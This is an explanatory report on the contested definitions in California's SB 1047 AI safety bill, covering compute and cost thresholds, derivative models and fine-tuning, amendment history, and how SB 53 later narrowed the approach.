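# The disputed definitions in California's SB 1047 and how SB 53 changed them

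## What SB 1047 proposed and why its definitions mattered

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required the companies that build these models to take reasonable care against catastrophes, including mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Legislature gave it final approval in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law also written by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 relies on disclosure and omits SB 1047's central requirement,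 a general duty to take reasonable care.

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are the outside organisations that promote it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists three sponsors for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Wiener was the bill's author, and Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern were coauthors.

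### Compute, weights, fine-tuning and open release

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. The final text of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI law as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. At the start of training, the weights are close to random and the model is useless. The developer then runs enormous amounts of data through it, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

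A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. SB 1047 set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, together with a training cost above $100 million. The bill's definition of a "computing cluster" required a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical speed. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the training compute of the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold.

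Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights again. It can cost a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. The committee used GPT-4 as its example, relying on leaked specifications that it described as possibly unreliable but probably about right. According to those specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's guidance to customers was that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee reckoned at about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the original training data. The comparison shows why a legislature might worry about what happens to a model after its developer has finished with it. It does not show that anyone can make a safe model dangerous for a few dollars, because a change in behaviour is a much smaller change than a new ability to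 do damage.

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how it releases the model. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests to it. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The committee, which used the broader term "open-source", saw advantages in both forms because outside experts can examine an open model and bad actors find a closed one harder to alter. The difference matters for a law about responsibility because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies from other people's computers.

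### The duties in the final bill

SB 1047 would have imposed duties at different stages of a model's life, the earliest of them before training. Before training began, the developer would have needed cybersecurity that could protect the model from theft and tampering, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. The developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, which meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy the developer controlled.

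The bill's central document was the safety and security protocol, a written plan for testing and safeguards. It had to be detailed enough for an outsider to readily check whether the developer had followed it. It also had to describe the tests, how they accounted for later modifications such as fine-tuning, and under what conditions the developer would shut the model down. Senior staff had to take responsibility for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, redacting it only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

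Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, the bill's term for the disasters it aimed to prevent. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The same rules applied when a developer used its own model internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

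Other duties continued for as long as the model stayed in use:

- From 1 January 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report.
- Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General.
- The developer had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to believe reasonably that one had occurred. Theft of the weights counted, and so did a model acting on its own in a way no user had asked for, provided that the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

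The Attorney General could sue to enforce these requirements and seek an injunction, damages or a penalty. The main penalty applied where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, it was capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 per cent. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those caps were about $10 million and $30 million.

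Several provisions reached beyond developers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers to state authorities. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations and guidance. If the Legislature provided funding, a consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

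### What the definitions decided

The bill's central provision prohibits a developer from releasing a covered model or a covered model derivative if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm. Few people would object to that rule as ordinary English, but its legal effect depends almost entirely on what its terms mean, and each of the disputed terms has a separate function.

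The definition of "covered model" determines which developers the bill binds. A company whose largest model falls below the threshold owes none of the developer's duties described above, however dangerous the model turns out to be. A small change in the threshold can therefore change which companies the law covers. The European Union's AI Act has a comparable threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's. By the committee's estimate, the leading models in June 2024 were at about the EU threshold, and no existing model reached California's.

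The definition of "critical harm" determined which outcomes SB 1047 covered. It included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes that a model commits with little human supervision; and other grave harms of comparable severity. An automated fraud that cost its victims $50 million would not have qualified, even though it would have been a serious crime.

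SB 1047 held developers to a standard of "reasonable care", which, unlike the other terms, the bill never defined. The phrase comes from ordinary negligence law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March text, cites the general rule in California's Civil Code that people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". SB 1047 left courts to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care by weighing four considerations, including how the developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

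Finally, the definition of "covered model derivative" determined which copies of a model a developer was responsible for. It included unmodified copies of a covered model, certain modified copies, and copies combined with other software. Some duties, such as shutdown and incident reporting, applied only to copies the developer controlled. The duty to take reasonable care over safeguards had no such limit, and this was the part of the bill that would have most directly affected open-weight release.

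These terms also depend on one another. A derivative is defined as a copy of a covered model, and a critical harm as one that a covered model or its derivative causes or materially enables. If the state changes the compute threshold, it therefore changes the reach of every other term. The drafters seem to have overlooked this in at least one place. The whistleblower section protects employees who warn that a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it expressly includes models that are not covered. But under a literal reading of the definition, a model that is neither covered nor a derivative cannot pose that risk. A court would probably have read the section generously, because the bill called for a liberal construction.

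Legislators knew from the start that AI is hard to define in a statute, and the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the Congressional Research Service on the problem. The definition has to be broad enough to survive changes in the technology and narrow enough for companies to know whether the law affects them. A fixed number such as 10^26 is clear but may become outdated. A phrase such as "reasonable care" can last for generations, but nobody knows exactly what it requires of an AI company until courts have decided some cases.

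### Ten rounds of amendment

Wiener's bill changed a great deal before it reached the governor. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August. The two committee analyses describe the March and June texts, and the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show what the later amendments changed.

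The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Wiener's office reported the result as 49 to 15 that day in its press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Because the Assembly had amended the bill, it went back to the Senate, which approved the new text the next day. Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, puts that last vote at 30 to 9 and dates the first Senate vote to 21 May. Tech Policy Press' legislative tracker, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gives the date of the veto.

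| Date in 2024 | Step | Main features of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced in the Senate | Original bill |
| 20 March | Amended in the Senate | Covers models above 10^26 FLOP or of similar performance. Duties turn on "hazardous capability". A developer can escape most of them by determining in advance that a model is safe (later the "limited duty exemption") |
| 8, 16 and 30 April | Amended in the Senate | Three further revisions |
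| 16 May | Amended in the Senate | Last revision before the first floor vote |
| 21 May | Passed by the Senate, 32–1 | |
| 5 June | Amended in the Assembly | Threshold now includes a training cost above $100 million |
| 20 June | Amended in the Assembly | Follows the committee hearing of 18 June. No limited duty exemption; a state body can revise the compute thresholds from 2027; outside audits from 2028 |
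| 3 July | Amended in the Assembly | Specifies unlawful acts and lets the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner sue |
| 19 August | Amended in the Assembly | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance". No Frontier Model Division (a planned state regulator) and no certification under penalty of perjury; audits start in 2026 |
| 22 August | Amended in the Assembly | Final changes; the official digest stays almost the same |
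| 28 August | Passed by the Assembly, 48–16 | |
| 29 August | Passed by the Senate as amended, 30–9 | |
| 3 September | Enrolled (final text prepared for the governor) | |
| 29 September | Vetoed by Governor Newsom | |

SB 1047 changed as it moved through the legislature, so the accuracy of a claim about it depends on when the claim was made. A critic who wrote in April that executives could face perjury charges over a safety certificate was correct, but that was no longer true by the end of August. The version that the Senate approved almost unanimously in May did not require a yearly outside audit. The Assembly added that requirement a month later and then made it start two years earlier than first planned.

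## Covered models and the thresholds of computing power and cost

The Legislature rewrote the definition of "covered model" several times, keeping the figure of 10^26 operations but changing the condition that accompanied it. Until June 2024 the bill covered a model that used more than 10^26 operations in training or that could be expected to perform about as well as one that did. From 5 June it covered a new model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The early definition would have covered more models as training methods improved, whereas the later one would have excluded more as computing became cheaper.

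### From "or" to "and"

The law blog Inside Global Tech pointed out that the figure matched the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI above which the order's testing and reporting requirements applied. The figure is the total number of operations in a whole training run, although some commentary, including that blog's, gave it as operations per second.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis includes Wiener's reasons for choosing the threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25. Safety tests suggested that these models did not yet have hazardous capabilities, the bill's early term for the ability to enable a catastrophe, but the tests had turned up warning signs. Wiener concluded that developers should start testing for such capabilities once they went past 10^26. No model of that size existed yet, so nobody had measured the danger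 at the threshold.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a model below a fixed threshold may eventually do everything that a model above it could do when the law was written. The bill as introduced in February tried to deal with this by also covering models with similar scores on common benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. It also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but were "of otherwise similar general capability". *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024), an essay from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, quoted this wording the week the bill was introduced and called the last part baffling. The drafters had not defined the capability or said what it should be similar to.

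The March amendments removed that category and tightened the performance test. In the text of 16 April, which kept the March wording of the test, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations was covered if its training compute was large enough that one could reasonably expect it to match a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The date fixed the standard at 2024 performance. If better methods had allowed a developer in 2027 to get from 2×10^25 operations what would have taken 10^26 in 2024, the new model would have been covered under the performance test despite falling below the compute threshold.

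The March text also included the phrase "in 2024" in the definition's main compute test. According to a footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the drafters had meant to delete it there. Read literally, the phrase could have limited that test to models trained in 2024, before the law took effect. Wiener agreed to remove it, and the April text omits it.

The performance test had deeper problems. The Senate committee asked who would determine which benchmarks were commonly used, and concluded that the definition lacked clarity. By Wiener's account, no developer had trained a model with 10^26 operations, so a company would have had to estimate the scores of a hypothetical 2024 model and then estimate whether its own untrained model would equal them. And because the standard stayed fixed while training methods improved, the compute needed to meet it would have fallen each year,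 until a test meant for frontier models applied to ordinary ones.

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody could tell what the thresholds meant in practice, and predicted that they would be obsolete within a year. Wiener could reduce one problem only by making the other worse, because the performance test that protected the definition from becoming obsolete also made it uncertain.

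The text of 5 June deleted the whole performance test and added the condition that the computing would cost more than $100 million at average market prices. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, explains that the cost condition is meant to exclude smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. They will be able to afford 10^26 operations, so a threshold in operations alone would eventually apply to them.

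Supporters had already used the $100 million figure to campaign for the bill. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on a website promoting it, described models above 10^26 operations, and others of similar capability, as models that "would cost over $100,000,000 to train". This was doubtful for the efficient models that the performance test was designed to catch, since they needed less computing. The June amendment turned the supporters' description into a legal requirement.

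### What 10^26 operations cost

The new definition's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, coincide when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. While computing costs more than that, any run above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the compute threshold alone determines what the bill covers. Once computing costs less, the cost threshold determines coverage instead.

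Companies rent chips by the hour, so the price per operation depends on how much useful work a chip does in that time. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Both figures are illustrative, and the real ones vary with the chip, the contract and the skill of the engineers. A run of 10^26 operations would need 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million, and the bill would cover the model. The same run would cost $100 million if chips rented for about $1.44 an hour. At any lower price, the bill would not cover the identical model.

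| Price per chip-hour | Cost of a run of 10^26 operations | Smallest run above which the bill applies |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 10^26 operations |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 operations |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 operations |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44×10^26 operations |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88×10^26 operations |

Better chips have the same effect as lower rents. A chip that did twice as much useful work for the same $2 an hour would cut the cost of the run to about $69 million. The final text, reproduced by AGORA, raised the dollar threshold each year from 2026 in line with California's consumer prices. Inflation would therefore have raised the threshold even as better hardware made computing cheaper.

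This shifted the definition from a rough measure of the model, the number of operations, toward a measure of the developer's resources, the cost in dollars. Under the final definition, two models with the same weights and abilities could have had different legal status because one company trained its model when chips were expensive and the other waited until prices fell.

### What rested on the developer's own assessment

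Under the final text, the developer calculated the cost itself, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Because the calculation used market prices, a company could not keep a model below the cost threshold by owning its chips or negotiating a large discount. Fixing the price at the start of training also let a company know before the run began whether the model would meet that threshold. The version of 5 June had referred less precisely to the time of training, which could span several months of changing prices.

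The bill named no price index and did not specify which chips or kinds of contract belonged in the average, so much still depended on judgement. Providers may charge very different hourly rates for on-demand use and for a reservation of a year or more. If those rates were $2.50 and $1.30 for the chip in the example, the same run would cost $174 million at the on-demand rate and $90 million at the reservation rate. A developer near the threshold would have had a strong reason to use the reservation rate.

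Cloud companies sell time on chips, but the definition priced the "quantity of computing power" used and left developers to choose how to convert operations into hours. Suppose the chip in the example has a theoretical speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of it in practice. A run of 10^26 operations would cost $139 million based on the hours it actually takes, but only $56 million based on the about 28 million chip-hours it would take at the theoretical speed. A court would probably have preferred the actual hours, because no developer could finish the run in the theoretical number.

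The word "reasonably" was the main protection against abuse, since the Attorney General could have challenged an absurd estimate in court. But a developer that decided its model was not covered would not have had to send its calculation to anyone, so the state might never have learned about a close case. If the developer rented its chips, there would have been some evidence, because the bill required operators of large clusters to check whether certain customers planned to train a covered model and to keep records for the Attorney General. A developer that trained on its own machines would have had no outside supplier to keep such records.

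Discretion over the price index mattered only for training runs that cost close to $100 million, since no index would have brought a billion-dollar run below the threshold. A company that planned to spend about $100 million could have reduced the run slightly, or waited for prices to fall, and avoided an annual audit and every other duty of a covered developer.

### A threshold the agency could raise but hardly lower

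In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection again considered whether the threshold would become obsolete. The leading models were still at about 10^25 operations, which was the European Union's threshold and a tenth of California's, and the committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. But it wrote that with better training data and better designs, a model of 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous enough to need covering. It also considered that in five years, models of 10^26 operations might be harmless and common compared with models a thousand times larger, and that testing them all rigorously would waste effort and overwhelm the regulator.

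The committee responded by letting a state body update the compute figure from 2027, at first the Frontier Model Division and, after the August amendments, the Government Operations Agency. The bill required the agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. The agency had to consider similar federal thresholds, the views of industry, academics and the open-source community, and the compute behind covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable critical harm. If it missed the deadline, the figure would stay at 10^26 until it acted.

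*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that the agency had no power over the cost figure. The Assembly committee presented this as a safeguard, since only the Legislature could extend the bill to cheaper models. The agency could therefore narrow the bill's coverage but do little to widen it. Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 operations would have excluded models between the old line and the new one. Lowering it would have added few models, because those below 10^26 operations would usually have failed the cost test anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), a commentator's close reading of the August text, made this point and predicted with great confidence that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027.

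In the worked example, $100 million buys 7.2×10^25 operations at $2 per chip-hour. The agency could have covered a few more models by lowering the computing threshold to that level, but lowering it further would have had no effect because smaller models would have cost less than $100 million to train. A model trained with 10^25 operations, the size in the committee's warning, would have cost about $14 million. The bill could have covered it only if the same chip rented for more than $14.40 an hour.

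The committee saw part of this difficulty, acknowledging that lawmakers might have to change the cost figure if models of 10^26 operations became both dangerous and cheaper than $100 million. A dangerous model of 10^25 operations, a case the committee had also raised, would have been even harder for the regulator to cover. The amendment gave the regulator a good way to exclude harmless models but almost no way to add a dangerous one that the definition missed.

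Fixing the cost figure in the statute was defensible because it made the promise to small companies believable. If an agency could have lowered the figure by regulation, a small company deciding whether to support the bill would have had to trust every future regulator. But the state would have had to pass another law to respond to dangerous models that were cheap to train, even though the bill gave the agency power to update the definition so that the state could respond faster.

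### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A regulator concerned with catastrophe cannot identify dangerous models in advance, so it needs to base its rules on something observable that tends to accompany danger. The case for using training compute is that a developer can know it before training starts, it is an objective number, small companies cannot afford large amounts of it, and more of it generally produces a more capable model.

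SB 1047's duties began before training, when a developer could not yet run benchmarks on a model but could estimate how many operations its training would take. A common estimate for language models multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.02×10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The estimate becomes less certain when a developer changes its plans. If a developer intended to stop at 9×10^25 operations but liked the results and continued to 1.1×10^26, its model would pass the threshold partway through training, after the bill's first duties would have applied.

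Counting operations is also more objective than scoring performance, provided that everyone agrees on what to count. Reinforcement learning makes that agreement harder. A model that has already learned from a large body of text attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and the rest into adjusting the weights. The bill did not specify whether both counted as training.

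The bill also did not explain how to add training stages together. A developer might use 8×10^25 operations on the first stage and another 4×10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.2×10^26. The natural reading is that one company trained one model and exceeded the threshold. But a lawyer could argue that the first stage produced a finished model below the threshold and that the second stage was fine-tuning. The bill's separate test for fine-tuned models applied only when the original model was already covered, so on this reading the model would have met neither test. The text did not settle the question, but the Attorney General would probably have won the argument because the bill called for a liberal construction.

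The most important premise is that models become more capable as training compute increases. Wiener's own explanation, as the Senate Judiciary Committee reported it, included the main qualification that average performance rises predictably with compute, while performance on any single task is less predictable. The bill addressed particular tasks, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and a model with mediocre general scores might be unusually good at one of them because of its training data. The Chamber of Commerce coalition objected that equating size with risk covers some harmless large models and misses some dangerous small ones. The second point is the stronger one. Governor Newsom later made a version of this argument central to his veto.

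Improvements in training weaken the premise further over time. *California's Effort to Strangle AI* described this already happening in early 2024, when new open-source models matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with a small fraction of its parameters. A parameter count does not measure compute, since a developer can train a small model on a very large amount of data. But the trend fits a concern that the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded, that more efficient training would soon make the compute threshold insufficient.

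Distillation exposes a gap in the wording as well as in the premise. A developer distills a model by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the small model picks up some of the large one's abilities without the computation needed to learn them from scratch. If a covered model took 3×10^26 operations to train and a distilled model took 10^24, the distilled model would fall far below the threshold. It would probably not be a covered model derivative either, because the bill defined derivatives as copies of a covered model, and a distilled model has its own weights. The final text required a developer to consider whether people could use its model to create another model, but only another *covered* model. If the distilled model then helped someone to cause a disaster, the state would have had to argue that the large model had materially enabled the harm through the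 distilled one.

The threshold also leaves out computing that takes place after training. A developer can often improve a finished model's answers without adding to its training compute, by letting it work on a problem for longer or by running it many times and selecting the best attempt. The bill's definition of post-training modification included giving a model new tools or data, and developers had to explain how their tests dealt with such changes, but this requirement applied only to models already over the threshold. A model trained with 9×10^25 operations would have stayed below the threshold however much computing its owner later used to run it.

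Under SB 1047, crossing the 10^26 threshold meant that a developer had to plan, test and take reasonable care. These objections would be nearly decisive if it had meant that the state considered the model dangerous, but they are weaker against a threshold that only assigned these duties. Including a harmless large model would have required a wealthy company to do some testing and undergo an annual audit, while missing a dangerous small one would have left the public with only the protection of existing law. On this view, compute was a sensible way to decide who should look for danger first, provided that someone could correct the threshold as the technology changed, but the June amendments allowed correction in only one direction.

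### Whether the bill bound startups and academics

Critics often described SB 1047 as a burden on small companies and university researchers. Brookings called this description potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill and collected examples. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, warned of harm to "budding coders and entrepreneurs". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the requirements exposed new developers to severe penalties. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of the cost of training.

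Brookings was right about the direct duties in the bill that the Legislature passed. A developer had none of these duties if it spent less than $100 million on computing for a new model and less than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's covered model. Mowshowitz found only a small exception, in the protections for whistleblowers. The rules for cluster operators applied to businesses with enormous computing facilities, which few startups have.

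The claim had a better basis in the spring. *California's Effort to Strangle AI* argued in February that the performance test would apply to startups, because it covered any model that was good enough, whatever its budget. This reading of the definition was correct, but the essay's evidence did not show that startups were close to being covered. The small models it described had caught up with GPT-3.5, while the bill's standard was a model more powerful than any in existence. Startups would have been at risk some years later, when better methods would have made the fixed 2024 standard easy to reach.

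Even then, a small developer could have claimed the limited duty exemption under the April text if its model would perform worse than an uncovered model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or worse than a model that already had the exemption. A startup working behind the frontier could often have made that comparison, but it would have had to certify the basis for its claim to a state agency under penalty of perjury. That is a considerable demand on a company with ten employees and no legal department. The amendment of 5 June removed most of the reason for concern by dropping the performance test.

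Andreessen Horowitz's point about fine-tuning was technically more accurate than Brookings acknowledged, at least for part of the summer. The June version that the Assembly committee analysed had a compute threshold for fine-tuning but no minimum cost, and the August amendments added the $10 million minimum. The difference was small in practice because, at the prices in the worked example, the compute threshold of 3×10^25 operations already cost about $42 million to reach.

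Even with the $100 million threshold, the bill could have harmed startups and academics indirectly. Many of them build on open-weight models from large companies, and they would have suffered if the bill had made those companies reluctant to publish their weights.

The final definition also did not exempt startups or universities as such, and it did not consider a developer's age, revenue or number of employees. A two-year-old company that raised enough money for the $139 million run in the example would have had the same duties as Google. A private university that received the computing as a gift would also have had those duties, because the test used the computing's market value regardless of what the developer paid. In 2025, SB 53 kept the figure of 10^26 operations but reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

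## Derivative models, shutdown and responsibility for modified copies

Suppose a company spends $139 million training a model and publishes the weights. A second company downloads them, spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning, and releases a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests. Someone then uses that version to attack a power grid. The first company supplied nearly everything that made the attack possible, but it never saw the altered version. The second made the decisive change, though it could not have built the model itself and may not know how to test one for catastrophic risks.

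The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every use of its model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this argument in its June analysis. Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, disagreed in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It wrote that when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not hold the manufacturer liable, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. But an AI developer, it argued, can train its model to refuse to help with destruction. Anthropic concluded that developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

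Open weights complicate the comparison with laptops. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train away its refusals, and the developer can't stop them, just as a laptop maker can't control what buyers do with its laptops. But the developer chooses whether to publish, knowing this may happen. The drafters of SB 1047 had to decide how much of other people's later work a developer should consider when making that choice.

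### From no transfer to a 25 per cent rule

Under the text of 16 May, which the Senate passed, responsibility for a modified model stayed with the developer of the original. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version of 5 June, shows the May wording alongside the changes. The May text defined a "derivative model" as any modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a combination of a model with other software. The only exception was a model that someone had trained entirely independently. Most of the bill's duties fell on developers of covered models that were not derivatives, so a company that started from someone else's covered model had almost no duties, however much it changed the model.

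*Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on the early text, gave the example of a developer that builds on Llama-3 400B, a large Meta model. The developer would have had no duties, and Meta would have remained responsible for the safety of the result. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, another early commentary, criticized the bill for not reasonably defining when someone was making a derivative rather than training a new model. Brookings defended the bill against many of its critics but considered this a real fault.

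The rule was hard on original developers and easy to exploit. It applied to derivatives of any AI model, including models too small for the bill to cover. A company could have downloaded an open-weight model that took 10^24 operations to train and then trained it with another 3×10^26. Under a literal reading of the rule, the result would have been both a covered model and a derivative, so the company would have escaped the main duties. The developer of the small model would have had no duties either, because its model was far below the threshold.

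The amendments of 5 June ended this by no longer counting a model as a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the computing used to train the original. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had suggested a similar rule, welcomed the change, although he thought other amendments made that day had badly damaged the bill. He reasoned that below 25 per cent, the original developer had done most of the work and should bear the consequences.

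A fine-tuner cannot apply a percentage threshold without knowing the original figure. The June text therefore required a developer that released a model others could fine-tune to give them enough information to tell whether they had reached the threshold. As Mowshowitz noted, this meant in practice disclosing how much computing had gone into the original, which companies often keep secret.

The 25 per cent rule also left unclear whether the altered model was a covered model. Suppose the original took 1.2×10^26 operations and a second company fine-tuned it with 4×10^25, or 33 per cent as much. If both amounts counted, the altered model was well over the compute threshold and the second company took on a developer's duties. If only the second company's computing counted, the model fell below the threshold and neither company was responsible for it. Anjney Midha, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz,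 similarly asked in an interview on the firm's website whether someone who fine-tunes another company's model should include the cost of the base model.

### The Assembly committee's rewrite

The Assembly committee found a cruder way for developers to evade the duties. The definition of a derivative model included unmodified copies, even those that the original developer owned and operated. A developer could therefore have trained a model, copied it to different machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. A judge might well have rejected such an obvious trick. But read literally, the exemption could have covered almost every model in commercial use, because a company that offers a model to the public normally runs many copies of it. The committee's amendments, which entered the bill on 20 June, replaced "derivative model" with "covered model derivative" and made developers responsible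 for both covered models and their derivatives.

The committee also rewrote the definition of "developer". The earlier version included anyone who created, owned or otherwise had responsibility for a model, but excluded several groups, including computing clusters and application developers who use other firms' models. The committee asked whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a cluster and used it to train its next model. The new definition defined a developer as a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing covered model with enough computing power.

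This definition was much clearer, but dropping ownership from it left a gap in the shutdown duty, which applied only to developers. If a company trained a covered model and then sold the only copy of the weights, the buyer would not be a developer because it had not trained the model. The seller would still be the developer but could no longer switch the model off, so nobody would have had to keep the ability to stop it.

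The committee's amendments also replaced the 25 per cent rule with a fixed threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations created a new covered model and became responsible for it. The original developer was responsible for copies with less fine-tuning, which remained derivatives.

The committee compared 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning with the 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4, which suggested that very small alterations could matter. Yet the original developer would be responsible for any alteration made with up to nearly a third of the computing used to train the smallest covered model. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote.

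By the usual estimate, training takes about six operations per weight per token. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on 200,000 tokens would therefore take about 1.2×10^18 operations, which would cost less than $2 at the earlier example's price of $2 per chip-hour. A developer could fine-tune the same model on about 5 trillion tokens, or 25 million times as many, before reaching the threshold of 3×10^25 operations.

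It is probably the expensive alterations, not the cheap ones, that make the threshold unworkable. Before release, a developer can test the effect of 200,000 tokens of hostile fine-tuning on its own model hundreds of times for very little money. It cannot test what another company might do with trillions of tokens of data that the developer has never seen. The committee's comparison was a good reason to make developers test for cheap fine-tuning, but its doubt about the threshold was strongest for expensive fine-tuning, where a lower figure would have passed responsibility to the fine-tuner sooner. The committee left the problem to the state's regulators, who could revise the figure from 2027.

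### The $10 million test

Anthropic asked in its July letter for a "more objective and predictable" threshold based on cost. Fine-tuning would create a new covered model if it cost at least $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Anthropic thought that developers rarely fine-tuned another developer's model on that scale, so the rule would affect only large companies. The $10 million minimum would have had almost no effect, because a covered model trained from scratch cost more than $100 million by definition, and 10 per cent of that already exceeds $10 million.

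Wiener added a $10 million test in August but kept the fixed compute threshold and left out the percentage. Under the test, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations as a developer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the test in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as further protection for the open-source ecosystem.

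The various rules would have transferred responsibility at very different points. The dollar amounts below again assume $2 per chip-hour.

| Rule | Fine-tuning needed to take over a model of 10^26 operations | Fine-tuning needed to take over a model of 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Text of 16 May | No amount | No amount |
| Text of 5 June: over 25% of original compute | 2.5×10^25 operations ($35 million) | 2.5×10^26 operations ($347 million) |
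| Text of 20 June: 3×10^25 operations | 3×10^25 operations ($42 million) | 3×10^25 operations ($42 million) |
| Anthropic's proposal: $10 million or 10% of original cost, whichever is greater | 10^25 operations ($14 million) | 10^26 operations ($139 million) |
| Final text: 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million | 3×10^25 operations ($42 million) | 3×10^25 operations ($42 million) |

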